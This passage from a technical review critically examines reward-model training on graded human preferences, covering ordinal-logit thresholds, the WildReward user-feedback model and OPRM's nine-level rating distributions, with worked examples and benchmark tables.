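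A soft label also cannot distinguish indifference from conflict. p is 0.5 if everyone finds two responses equally good, or if half the annotators strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models that predict a distribution of rewards for each response, whose spread reflects differences between people. These models were better at telling divisive pairs from agreed ones, with an AUROC 0.16 higher (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

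## Learned thresholds for graded preferences

With margins, weights or fractional votes, a developer has to choose a number for every grade. Afsharrad and colleagues apply the ordered logit to the difference in reward and learn the boundaries between grades during training. Much of this approach is older, although they call it the first principled framework for training reward models on graded preferences. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* notes that Rao and Kupper added a threshold for ties to the Bradley-Terry model in 1967. ROIAL fitted one utility function to both comparisons and ordered labels in 2020, and Liu and colleagues had already proposed a probability model for graded preferences. The new step seems to be training a large neural reward model and its thresholds together.

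### From a reward difference to seven grades

Let s be response A's reward minus response B's, and let the grade z run from −3 (B is much better) to 3 (A is much better), with 0 for responses of about equal quality. Six thresholds, t(−3) < t(−2) < t(−1) < t(1) < t(2) < t(3), divide the possible differences into seven intervals. For example,

P(z = 0) = σ(t(1) − s) − σ(t(−1) − s),

P(z = 1) = σ(t(2) − s) − σ(t(1) − s),

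P(z = 3) = 1 − σ(t(3) − s).

The likelihood loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the annotator's grade. Suppose the thresholds are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and A's reward is 1 higher than B's. The table compares the likelihood loss for each possible grade with the all-threshold loss and the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

| Annotator's grade | Probability | Likelihood loss | All-threshold loss | Bradley-Terry loss |
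|---|---|---|---|---|
| B much better | 0.02 | 4.02 | 9.87 | 1.31 |
| B better | 0.06 | 2.85 | 5.87 | 1.31 |
| B slightly better | 0.11 | 2.24 | 3.37 | 1.31 |
| About equal | 0.20 | 1.63 | 1.87 | – |
| A slightly better | 0.24 | 1.41 | 1.37 | 0.31 |
| A better | 0.26 | 1.35 | 1.87 | 0.31 |
| A much better | 0.12 | 2.13 | 3.87 | 0.31 |

Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, both ordered losses depend on the strength of the preference, and they penalise a gap that is too wide as well as one that is too narrow. For the grade "A slightly better", the slope of the likelihood loss is

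1 − σ(t(1) − s) − σ(t(2) − s),

which is −0.44 at s = 0, zero at s = 1 and 0.89 at s = 4. Training therefore moves the gap towards 1, the middle of that grade's interval. The middle of the interval for "A better" is 2.25. Every grade except the two strongest has such a target, which the margin and scaled losses cannot provide.

In the same example, a difference of 1 lies in the interval for "A slightly better", but "A better" is more probable because its interval is wider. Choosing the interval that contains the difference can therefore give a different prediction from choosing the most probable grade, although Afsharrad and colleagues describe the two rules as equivalent. The accuracy of predicted grades can depend on which rule the researchers applied.

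### Six yes/no questions

The all-threshold loss turns each threshold into a yes/no question about the grade. If the annotator in the example calls A slightly better, the six penalties are as follows.

| Threshold | Question | Correct answer | Model's probability of yes | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | Is the grade above "B much better"? | yes | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −1.5 | Is it above "B better"? | yes | 0.92 | 0.08 |
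| −0.5 | Is it above "B slightly better"? | yes | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | Is it above "about equal"? | yes | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 1.5 | Is it above "A slightly better"? | no | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 3 | Is it above "A better"? | no | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The penalties add up to 1.37. The two middle questions determine the sign of the preference. B is better if both answers are no, A is better if both are yes, and the responses are about equal if only the first is yes. The other four questions concern the strength of the preference. A sign term like EMPATHIC's would add weight to the sign but provide no information about strength.

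If annotators could not give a grade of 0, the two middle thresholds would merge into one at zero. The likelihood loss for a pair in which A is preferred would then split into two parts:

−log P(grade) = −log σ(s) − log P(grade given that A is preferred).

The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the grade adds the second. EMPATHIC's loss has a similar split, but its network has a separate logit for each level. Here both parts depend on the same difference s, so learning how strong a preference is also changes the rewards that determine the ranking.

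The paper's formula for the all-threshold loss appears to contain an error. As printed, it puts "A slightly better" between the same two thresholds as "about equal", and also shifts the two stronger grades in A's favour down by one interval. The grades in B's favour are correct. If the code has the same error, the experiments understate how well this loss performs.

### Keeping the scale finite

Multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number leaves every pair in the same interval but changes the loss. In the example, the loss for "A slightly better" is 1.41. It falls to 0.77 if the rewards and thresholds are doubled and to 0.01 if they are multiplied by ten. The model's logistic noise has a fixed size, so larger rewards and thresholds make the noise relatively smaller and the predictions more confident.

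Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair is already in the correct interval, any such stretching lowers both ordered losses, which approach zero as the scale grows, so training has no finite best solution. Pairs in the wrong interval counteract this effect. If the annotator in the example had called the responses about equal, multiplying everything by ten would raise the loss from 1.63 to 5.01. But a large network can fit most of its training pairs, and without restraint the thresholds kept growing throughout training on HelpSteer3.

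The researchers therefore add a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. This also restrains the rewards, because the reward gap for a slight preference has to stay between two thresholds that the penalty keeps small. The restraint is weaker for "much better", which has no upper threshold. If every pair in a data set had that grade and the network could fit them all, widening the gaps would keep lowering the loss without moving the thresholds. The penalty therefore does not guarantee a finite solution, although the paper claims it does. In the experiments the rewards did settle, probably because the same network had to fit pairs of every grade.

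Developers must choose λ, as they must choose a margin, and its best value in the experiments ranged from 0.1 to 5 depending on the model and data set. Lower values made training unstable, and values above 10 constrained the thresholds too much. The penalty also pulls all the thresholds towards zero, so their final positions depend on λ as well as on how annotators used the grades.

To keep the thresholds in order, the model learns the gaps between them. In the symmetric version,

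t(1) = e^(a1), t(2) = t(1) + e^(a2), t(3) = t(2) + e^(a3),

and the negative thresholds mirror the positive ones. An exponential is always positive, so no training step can put the thresholds in the wrong order. Values of −0.69, 0 and 0.41 for a1, a2 and a3 give the thresholds in the example. The thresholds train with a learning rate 1,000 times that of the network. With λ = 0.1 they moved in sudden jumps between stable periods, especially the outer ones, and rewards were unreliable during the jumps. The researchers excluded versions of the model saved at those times.

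### When the thresholds are symmetric

Suppose that swapping the rewards of two responses reverses the grade, so that A is "much better" than B exactly as often as B would be "much better" than A after the swap. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the thresholds must then be symmetric. For the strongest grades, the two probabilities are σ(s − t(3)) and σ(s + t(−3)). These are equal for every s only if t(−3) = −t(3), and the same reasoning then shows that the next pair of thresholds is symmetric too.

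The paper motivates the asymmetric version by suggesting that annotators may hesitate more to endorse a response strongly than to criticise one strongly. That bias would matter for ratings of single responses, but when two responses are compared, strongly preferring A is the same answer as strongly rejecting B, and which response is called A is usually arbitrary. The obvious source of asymmetry in comparisons is the position of the responses on the screen.

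HelpSteer2 contains a possible example. Wang and colleagues report that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6 per cent of pairs and the first in 36.5 per cent. They suggest that stronger chatbots may have written more of the second responses, or that people favour what they read last. Only a bias towards the last response would make the thresholds asymmetric. If that bias explains the difference and is uniform, a single number that shifts all six thresholds together would represent it, without the need for six independent thresholds.

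### Twelve comparisons

Afsharrad and colleagues started from three chatbots with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which were versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Zephyr. They trained reward models on HelpSteer2 or HelpSteer3 and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench, for a total of 12 settings. They compared the likelihood loss with symmetric thresholds, the same loss with asymmetric thresholds, and the all-threshold loss with asymmetric thresholds. The baselines were the margin loss, the scaled loss and soft labels. Both benchmarks count how often a model gives the better response a higher reward, so they test only the sign of the reward difference. The table gives total scores as percentages and shows only the best of the three baselines in each setting.

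| Benchmark and training data | Base model | Best baseline | Likelihood, symmetric | Likelihood, asymmetric | All-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer2 | Llama | 65.7 (margin) | 65.1 | 61.6 | 65.8 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer2 | Mistral | 63.0 (scaled) | 64.7 | 58.0 | 60.1 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer2 | Zephyr | 62.7 (soft label) | 63.7 | 57.3 | 61.4 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer3 | Llama | 67.3 (scaled) | 67.6 | 66.6 | 64.8 |
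| RM-Bench, HelpSteer3 | Mistral | 62.0 (margin) | 60.1 | 60.8 | 56.5 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer3 | Zephyr | 60.9 (margin) | 61.5 | 56.3 | 55.3 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer2 | Llama | 80.2 (margin) | 84.3 | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer2 | Mistral | 80.0 (scaled) | 77.9 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer2 | Zephyr | 80.7 (soft label) | 76.8 | 77.7 | 79.2 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer3 | Llama | 80.5 (soft label) | 80.7 | 76.5 | 76.4 |
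| RewardBench, HelpSteer3 | Mistral | 75.6 (scaled) | 74.9 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer3 | Zephyr | 73.0 (scaled) | 76.4 | 68.5 | 67.4 |

The symmetric likelihood loss has the highest score in seven of the 12 settings, a baseline in four and the all-threshold loss in one. According to the paper, the symmetric method outperforms all the baselines by 2 to 5 per cent on average. This is roughly right when each method's scores are averaged over all 12 settings. The symmetric method averages 71.1, compared with 69.4 for the scaled loss, 69.1 for the margin loss and 66.8 for soft labels. But its average lead over the best baseline in each setting is only 0.2 points. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the symmetric method, because the best of three noisy scores is often high by chance. Still, a developer who is able to try all three baselines should expect little improvement from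 learned thresholds.

Learning the thresholds does not seem to be enough by itself, since the two asymmetric methods average 67.6 and 68.0, below the margin and scaled losses. The symmetric version beats the asymmetric version of the same loss in 10 of 12 settings, by an average of 3.5 points. The asymmetric version has only three more parameters, out of billions, so overfitting seems an unlikely cause. It builds all its thresholds upwards from the lowest one, so a change to that threshold moves the other five, which may make training less stable.

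Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that human preferences are symmetric, but benchmark scores are indirect evidence for this. The fitted positions of the asymmetric thresholds would be more informative. The paper never combines the all-threshold loss with symmetric thresholds. With asymmetric thresholds, the all-threshold loss outperforms the likelihood loss in all six HelpSteer2 settings but does worse in all six HelpSteer3 settings, so neither is clearly better.

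All the experiments used a single random seed, and the paper gives no error bars. Several of the seven wins are by less than one point. On RM-Bench's programming questions, the models trained on HelpSteer2 scored between 48 and 54 per cent, which is about chance, so most of the variation in their totals comes from chat and safety. The ranking of the baselines also varies, with the scaled loss beating the margin loss in seven settings and losing in five.

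### Predicting the grade

Learned thresholds should have a clearer advantage in predicting the strength of a preference, which the baselines were not designed to do. On HelpSteer2, Afsharrad and colleagues trained the three baselines on Llama, froze them, and fitted thresholds to their reward differences for comparison. The table gives results on 448 held-out pairs. The last row is an estimate for always predicting 0, based on the distribution of grades that Wang and colleagues report for the whole data set.

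| Method | Exact | Within one level | Within two levels | Mean error in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric likelihood, thresholds learned jointly | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% | 1.06 |
| Margin loss, thresholds fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% | 2.18 |
| Soft labels, thresholds fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% | 1.73 |
| Scaled loss, thresholds fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 2.67 |
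| Always predicting 0 | 22% | 55% | 83% | 1.40 |

The jointly trained model does better than the constant guess on every measure, though its lead in exact accuracy is modest, so it has learned something about preference strength. The three baselines do worse than the constant guess on every measure, which suggests that the procedure for fitting their thresholds failed. Comparing the joint model with these baselines therefore gives only weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that thresholds have to be learned jointly.

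The likely cause is that the researchers fitted these thresholds to the same pairs they had used to train the reward models. After several passes through the data, a model can give memorised pairs wide reward gaps in the right direction, but equally wide gaps on new pairs will often be in the wrong direction. The margin model's share within two levels fell from 95.7 per cent on training pairs to 59.6 per cent on held-out ones. The procedure also could not shrink the frozen rewards to match the model's fixed noise. A fairer test would fit the thresholds and one scaling factor to pairs not used to train the reward model.

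In HelpSteer2, a grade of 0 comes from disagreement between annotators, not from a declared tie. Wang and colleagues excluded these pairs, which left 6,766 for training and 352 for validation. Afsharrad and colleagues report 8,677 and 448, which match the data set with the zeros included. Their model therefore treats averaged disagreement as evidence that two responses are about equally good. This may be reasonable for answers such as −1, −1 and 1. However, the paper does not explain how the baselines handled a grade of 0, so the models with ordered losses may have been trained on about 28 per cent more pairs than the baselines.

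Elsewhere, the paper reports that the symmetric method predicts about 55 per cent of grades exactly and 85 per cent within one level on HelpSteer3's validation data, much higher than the 29.7 and 72.5 per cent on HelpSteer2. The difference may reflect HelpSteer3's larger size or its different distribution of grades. Without a constant-guess baseline for HelpSteer3, it is hard to judge how good 55 per cent is. The researchers also used validation accuracy to choose which saved version of each model to report, so the higher figures may be slightly optimistic. The same may apply to the results on the 448 HelpSteer2 pairs, because HelpSteer2 has no separate test set.

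### How large the errors are

A reward model that strongly prefers a bad response can harm an agent more than one that slightly prefers it. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore measured the error margin, which is how much higher the model scores the worse response when it ranks a pair wrongly. They compared the symmetric likelihood loss with the plain Bradley-Terry loss on RewardBench, using Llama models trained on HelpSteer2. The plain loss gave 433 errors with an average margin of 3.827, while the symmetric loss gave 282 errors with an average margin of 0.501, which is 87 per cent lower. The largest margins were about 20 for the plain loss and 2.5 for the symmetric one.

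The researchers did not normalise these reward differences. Dividing all the plain model's rewards by 7.6 would also lower its average error margin to about 0.5, without changing any rankings. An agent that simply maximises reward would behave the same with either set of rewards. If training also penalises moving away from the original chatbot, dividing that penalty by 7.6 as well would preserve the balance between reward and penalty.

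The raw margins have some meaning because both models assume logistic noise of the same size. A margin of 3.827 in the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to a 0.98 probability that the worse response is better, so the plain model was badly overconfident when wrong. But the plain loss falls when all its rewards grow, and only the ordered model had a penalty to prevent this. In related runs on HelpSteer3, this penalty kept validation rewards between roughly −2 and 2. The smaller margins could therefore come from the penalty, the use of grades, or both.

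To help separate these causes, researchers could add comparisons with a Bradley-Terry model that penalizes large rewards and a model trained on soft labels, which also discourage wide gaps. Dividing each model's average margin on errors by its average margin on correct rankings would remove the effect of scale.

The fall in the number of errors does not depend on scale, so it is better evidence for the ordered loss. However, 282 errors on RewardBench's 2,985 tasks mean an accuracy of 90.6 per cent, whereas the main results give 84.3 per cent for the same kind of model. The main score is an average over four categories of different sizes, which may explain part of the gap. The error analysis may also have used a different saved version of the model.

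### Training on wrong grades

Afsharrad and colleagues also corrupted some of the HelpSteer2 grades and retrained the symmetric Llama model. In one test, they moved each selected grade up or down by one level at random. In the other, they replaced it with a grade drawn at random from all seven. The table gives the resulting scores.

| Grades corrupted | Shifted, RewardBench | Shifted, RM-Bench | Random, RewardBench | Random, RM-Bench |
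|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 65.4 | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 67.3 | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 66.9 | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 65.5 | 72.2 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 64.7 | 53.2 | 45.2 |

Shifting every grade by one level barely affected the scores. The paper attributes this to thresholds that absorb annotators' systematic biases, but upward and downward shifts were equally likely, so the noise was not systematic. The researchers did not test the effect of an annotator who always exaggerates, which would push every grade away from 0.

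A one-level shift also cannot reverse a preference. "A slightly better" becomes either "about equal" or "A better", and only pairs that started at 0 acquire a new sign. Both benchmarks test only the sign, so it is unsurprising that scores stayed stable. The stability also raises doubt about how much the exact grades contribute to ranking, because nearly all were wrong in the 100 per cent condition. The shifted grades still separated strong preferences from weak ones fairly well, so coarse information about strength may matter more than the exact grades. The model also predicted the correct grades on clean validation data similarly well at every level of shifting, as one would hope when the errors cancel out on average.

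Random replacement does reverse some preferences. A random grade has the opposite sign to the original three times in seven, so replacing half the grades reverses about 21 per cent of preferences and leaves 71 per cent with the correct sign. RewardBench accuracy fell by 8.6 points at that level. The gradual decline is reassuring, but the researchers did not test any other loss on the same corrupted data, so a plain Bradley-Terry model might be just as robust, especially to shifts that don't change the sign.

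These tests also give a rough idea of how much single runs vary. On RewardBench's reasoning tasks, the model scored 72.6 per cent with 75 per cent of grades shifted and 88.1 per cent with all of them shifted. More noise should not improve reasoning by 15 points, so much of that gap is probably chance. The model trained entirely on random grades scored 66.8 per cent on reasoning. Most of the differences between losses in the 12 main comparisons are much smaller than that 15-point gap, although totals over four categories should vary less than scores in a single category.

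### Training a chatbot

The main purpose of a reward model is to train an agent, but Afsharrad and colleagues did not train one with theirs. They describe how to use their losses in direct preference optimisation, replacing the difference in reward with a quantity computed from the chatbot's own probabilities, and leave the experiment to future work. No one seems to have independently replicated their results.

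*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* reports the closest test, which used fixed, equally spaced margins instead of learned thresholds. The researchers trained chatbots on HelpSteer3 with and without the margins, and a separate reward model judged their responses to 800 prompts. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the chatbot trained with margins won 54.8 per cent of comparisons with the one trained without them (95 per cent confidence interval 51.4 to 58.2). With 1 billion parameters it won 50.6 per cent, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Grades can apparently help a chatbot a little, but these results come from single training runs and were judged by another model.

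The same paper questions the assumption, shared by the ordered logit and the Bradley-Terry model, that the noise is the same for every prompt. Suppose a vague prompt doubles the noise in the earlier example, where A leads by 1. The probability of "A much better" rises from 0.12 to 0.27 and that of "B much better" from 0.02 to 0.12. A model with fixed noise cannot match this by changing the reward difference, because any change that makes one extreme grade more likely makes the other less likely. It would therefore misestimate these probabilities on the prompts that divide annotators.

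To allow for this, the researchers learned a noise scale for each prompt and divided both the reward difference and the margin by it. Most prompts have only one pair of responses, too little to estimate a separate scale, so the researchers trained a small network to predict the scale from features of the prompt. In a version that also corrected for the length of responses, the 8-billion-parameter chatbot won 65.3 per cent of comparisons with ordinary direct preference optimisation, against 56.6 per cent with the same scale for every prompt. The researchers caution that the learned scale may reflect errors in their models as well as uncertainty among annotators. One could divide learned thresholds by a prompt's noise scale in the same way, but nobody seems to have tried it.

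## Ordered levels for single chatbot responses (WildReward, OPRM)

Afsharrad and colleagues treated graded comparisons as ordinal regression on the difference between two rewards, which doesn't establish whether either response is good. Two systems from 2026 instead predict ordered levels for one response at a time, much as earlier researchers did for clips of robot behaviour. WildReward learns from what users wrote after reading a chatbot's answer. The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM) learns nine rating levels, mostly from ordinary comparisons. Both predict a probability distribution over levels for each response and then compute an expected score from it.

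### Levels from users' next messages

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback from WildChat, a large public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers kept the English and Chinese conversations and had an AI model, gpt-oss-120b, sort each user's next message into one of five categories, four of which became reward levels.

| Reward level | Category | Typical next message |
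|---|---|---|
| 1 | explicit rejection | the answer is wrong or misses the question |
| 2 | error correction | the last step of the calculation is wrong |
| – | neutral ambiguity | an unrelated new question |
| 3 | positive engagement | an enthusiastic question that builds on the answer |
| 4 | explicit satisfaction | thanks, the problem is solved |

Most messages contain no verdict. In a sample of 10,000, gpt-oss-120b classified about 82 per cent as neutral, 17 per cent as negative and 1 per cent as positive. The researchers instructed the model to choose neutral unless there was strong evidence of a verdict, and left the remaining neutral cases out of the training data.

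They first recovered some positive examples from the neutral category. If a neutral message closely resembled a message with positive feedback within two turns of it, they assumed the user was still satisfied and relabelled it as positive. The assumption held in 18 of the 20 cases they checked. This step added about 12,310 examples and enlarged the positive group by 29 per cent.

The labelling instructions also contain a less cautious rule. When a message was unclear, gpt-oss-120b could judge the chatbot's answer itself and assign positive engagement to a very good answer or explicit rejection to a poor one. Peng and colleagues do not report how many labels came from this rule, but judging by their other figures, it was probably a lot. Only about one in 18 non-neutral messages was positive in the first sample, compared with about one in four in the final data, even before the researchers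 recovered the extra examples. The instructions for the first sample already counted enthusiastic follow-up questions as positive, so a new category cannot explain the increase. Many of the labels meant to record users' reactions may therefore be the model's assessments of the answers.

Some users complained when the chatbot rightly refused a dangerous request. WildReward used gpt-oss-120b to find and correct about 572 of these cases, only 0.3 per cent of the 186,000 final examples. Without this correction, the smaller WildReward model's accuracy at preferring a justified refusal fell from 90.4 to 28.5 per cent, while its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request rose from 72.0 to 97.0 per cent. Both changes are far larger than the few points that usually separate one loss function from another.

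The order of the levels is also less certain than it looks, because they rank how users express themselves, which is related to answer quality but not the same thing. A polite user may write "thanks" after a mediocre answer, while an absorbed user may follow a good answer with the next question and no thanks.

### The loss and the expected score

WildReward uses the boundary loss, which adds up a yes/no cross-entropy for each boundary between levels. Suppose the model gives an answer a 0.9 probability of being above level 1, 0.7 of being above level 2 and 0.2 of being above level 3. If the true level is 3, the loss is

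−log 0.9 − log 0.7 − log 0.8 = 0.69.

If the user rejected the answer, it is 3.73. The score for the answer is

R = 1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3),

which is 2.8 in this example. The level probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, and averaging the numbers 1 to 4 with these weights also gives 2.8.

The three answers can contradict each other, as they can with Frank and Hall's separate classifiers, because nothing in the loss prevents it. If they did, the score would still lie between 1 and 4, so an agent could train on it, but a developer could no longer read the output as a distribution.

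The model card for the released system, THU-KEG's *WildReward 8B*, describes a scale from 1 to 5 with neutral as level 3. If the training data contain no neutral cases, as in the paper, then "above level 2?" and "above level 3?" always have the same correct answer. The loss therefore counts the distinction between positive and negative feedback twice, which is equivalent to including a sign term with a weight of 1. The score also separates an error correction from positive engagement by two points, instead of one as on the paper's scale.

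### Benchmarks, calibration and a trained chatbot

Peng and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, starting from Alibaba's Qwen3. The table compares the larger model with three reward models trained mainly on comparisons or human ratings. RM-Bench's hard questions pair a correct but plain answer with a wrong but more polished one. PPE Correctness tests whether a model can pick correct answers from a large set.

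| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, normal | RM-Bench, hard | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildReward, 8B | 86.0 | 83.5 | 78.4 | 69.7 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.4 | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 | 60.6 | 59.7 |
| Nemotron, 70B | 93.9 | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 | 63.2 | 65.8 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 95.1 | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 64.4 | 70.2 |

WildReward is well behind on RewardBench but far ahead on the hard questions. The preprint suggests that real users complain about long, wrong answers, which teaches the model to ignore polish. This is plausible, but the models also differ in their starting point, data and loss. The preprint does not compare the boundary loss with cross-entropy, squared error or a simple positive/negative label on the same data. Its results therefore show that users' reactions can train a useful reward model, but not how much the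 order of the levels contributed. In a better-controlled test of user diversity, models trained on the same amount of data did better when the examples came from ten times as many users.

To measure calibration, the researchers converted the score gap between two answers into a confidence, using a logistic curve they fitted to half of RM-Bench's normal questions. On the other half, confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 2.76 percentage points, compared with 8.81 for ArmoRM. A model with uninformative scores could reach zero on this measure if it gave every pair the same confidence and that confidence equalled its overall accuracy. Accuracy at different score gaps is more persuasive evidence. About half of the pairs had a gap above 0.2, and accuracy on these was 87 per cent. Accuracy on the rest must have been roughly 70 per cent, so a larger gap does indicate a more reliable ranking.

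The WildReward paper also tested whether scores are comparable across prompts. On 948 held-out WildChat answers labeled positive or negative, WildReward separated the two groups much better than Bradley-Terry reward models did. Absolute levels should help with this, because comparisons are only between answers to the same prompt. But the test data came from the same source as WildReward's training data and mostly relied on the same AI annotator, which gave WildReward an advantage regardless of its loss function.

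The researchers used WildReward to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chatbot with direct preference optimisation. For each of 20,000 prompts, the chatbot wrote eight responses during training and learned to favour the one with the highest score and avoid the one with the lowest.

| Chatbot | Average of six tests | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.1 | 33.1 | 55.7 |
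| Trained with ArmoRM | 60.4 | 37.9 | 57.7 |
| Trained with WildReward | 62.6 | 41.3 | 63.5 |

The gains are largest on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, where another AI model judged the responses. Mathematics and instruction following improved by two to four points. When the chatbot wrote its responses before training rather than during it, the average rose only to 58.6. This method uses the scores only to pick the best and worst of eight responses, so it does not test whether the distances between scores are meaningful. Peng and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning, where those distances would matter, because of its cost and instability.

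### A distribution from nine rating tokens

In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, OPRM gets its distribution from a language model's ordinary output. OPRM prompts the model to rate a response from 1 to 9 and ends the prompt just before the rating. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). OPRM keeps only the probabilities of the nine digits and rescales them to add up to 1. The scale stops at 9 because most language models split 10 into two tokens, which would require a second step of computation.

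The training data are comparisons without grades. To connect them to the ratings, OPRM computes the probability that a rating drawn for the preferred response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ P(A has rating s) × P(B has a rating below s), summed over s = 1, …, 9.

Suppose the model gives two responses these probabilities, and none to the other ratings:

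| Response | Rating 5 | Rating 6 | Rating 7 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 6.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.8 |

A rating of 6 for A beats only a 5 for B, and a 7 beats a 5 or a 6, so A wins with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.44. B wins with probability 0.22, and they tie with probability 0.34. If people preferred A, the loss is −log 0.44 = 0.82. The loss counts ties as failures, so training also pushes the two distributions apart when the model predicts the same ratings for both responses.

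Moving some of A's probability up one level raises A's chance of winning by the amount moved times B's probability on the level A leaves. For instance, moving 0.1 from 5 to 6 raises it by 0.1 × 0.4, from 0.44 to 0.48. Once the distributions no longer overlap, as when A is certain to get a 6 and B a 5, the loss is zero and stops pushing them apart, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss would keep widening the gap.

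This loss uses only the order of the ratings, so replacing the numbers 1 to 9 with any other increasing values would leave it unchanged. It also does not determine where on the scale a response belongs, since ratings of 2 and 1 satisfy a comparison as well as ratings of 9 and 8. Without further labels, the absolute meaning of a rating has to come from the prompt and from what the language model already learned about such scales.

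The loss and the final score can rank two responses differently. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer A to B, and the model gives B a score of 5 with probability 1. The model can match that preference rate by giving A a score of 6 with probability 0.7 and a score of 1 with probability 0.3. A's expected score is then 4.5, below B's 5.

### Region Flooding Tuning

To tie the ratings to absolute quality, the researchers added coarse labels. Ratings 1 to 3 mean "bad", 4 to 6 "normal" and 7 to 9 "good". A simple version of the idea, Region Tuning, counts only combinations of ratings that match both labels. If A is good and B is bad, the model gets credit only when A's rating is between 7 and 9 and B's is between 1 and 3. If both are bad, it gets credit only for combinations such as 3 and 1, so a preferred response cannot earn a high rating just by beating a worse one.

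When the labels differ, the Region Tuning loss depends only on the total probability in each region, because every rating from 7 to 9 beats every rating from 1 to 3. The loss therefore doesn't favour a 9 over a 7 for the good response. Region Flooding Tuning corrects this by enlarging the set of credited rating pairs from a square to a triangle, in which a higher rating for the preferred response beats more ratings of the rejected one. The loss then again favours ratings closer to the ends of the scale.

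GPT-4o supplied most of the quality labels by scoring each response on several aspects. The researchers averaged each response's scores and divided the averages into three levels. They also checked answers in mathematics and programming, and changed the label of any incorrect answer to "bad".

The tuned OPRM's scores are easier to interpret. In one test question about grammar, both responses are correct, and people preferred the first for its explanation. A Bradley-Terry model scored them 0.24 and −1.12, while the tuned OPRM scored them 8.81 and 8.14. In a geometry question where only the first response is correct, the Bradley-Terry scores were 0.03 and −2.70, and the tuned OPRM's were 8.06 and 3.13. Only the tuned OPRM's scores make clear that the rejected grammar answer is good and the rejected geometry answer is not.

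Tests on larger sets support this. The researchers grouped the 32-billion-parameter model's ratings into the three quality levels and compared its confidence with labels that GPT-4o and people had checked. Region Flooding Tuning reduced the average mismatch from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points. But GPT-4o also helped make the training labels, so some of this improvement may come from learning GPT-4o's standards.

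### What the 2.9 to 7.4 per cent compares

According to the paper's summary, the method improves accuracy by 2.9 to 7.4 per cent over prior reward models. These figures match the 32-billion-parameter OPRM's lead, in percentage points, over the best and worst public models in the comparison. It averaged 74.2 over four benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4o acting as a judge and 66.8 for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. The smallest OPRM scored 70.4, slightly below GPT-4o. The paper also reports an average that excludes RewardBench because of known data contamination. On that average, the 32-billion-parameter version's lead over GPT-4o falls to 2.3 points.

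The public models differ from OPRM in much more than their loss, so training the same model with both losses gives a fairer estimate of what the ordered ratings add to accuracy. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did 1.1 to 2.1 points worse with the Bradley-Terry loss than with OPRM's loss.

OPRM without Region Flooding Tuning also had the highest average. Adding the tuning changed the averages of the four model sizes by −0.1, −0.3, −0.3 and +0.7 points. It raised accuracy on PPE Correctness by 1.1 to 2.1 points but lowered it on RewardBench for every size. The researchers attribute this to noise in the AI labels, which would explain why the gains appeared where they could check answers.

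Six experts judged role-play dialogues as good, normal or bad. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 31,000 of these examples scored better than one trained on an equal amount of general data that had comparisons but no quality labels. The table gives average scores over four measures, such as how often the highest-rated response was a good one.

| Loss | Uses the quality labels | Role-play data only | General data added |
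|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | no | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | yes | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| OPRM | no | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| OPRM with Region Flooding Tuning | yes | 65.4 | 70.2 |

OPRM did about as well without the labels as the scaled loss did with them. Region Flooding Tuning beat the scaled loss by 1.2 and 2.3 points with the same labels, so how a loss uses the labels seems to matter, although the differences are modest and come from one kind of task.

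Another comparison separates the effect of the loss from that of the expected score. The researchers trained an ordinary three-class classifier, which treats the classes as unordered, on the quality labels. Ranking responses by the most probable class gave an average of 54.3. Ranking them by the expected score, with values of 2, 5 and 8 for the classes, gave 70.6. OPRM with Region Flooding Tuning reached 73.9. Most of the improvement from 54.3 to 73.9 therefore came from averaging over the levels, which requires no change to the training loss. Part of the remaining 3.3 points may come from OPRM's use of comparisons, which can rank two responses within the same class.

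OPRM shows the same pattern. Its accuracy fell by 8.7 to 17.5 points when the researchers used the most probable rating instead of the expected score, mainly because many responses then tied. Moving the boundaries between bad, normal and good changed the average by only 0.1 points. The researchers did not train a chatbot with OPRM, so all these results concern ranking and calibration.

### Levels need values

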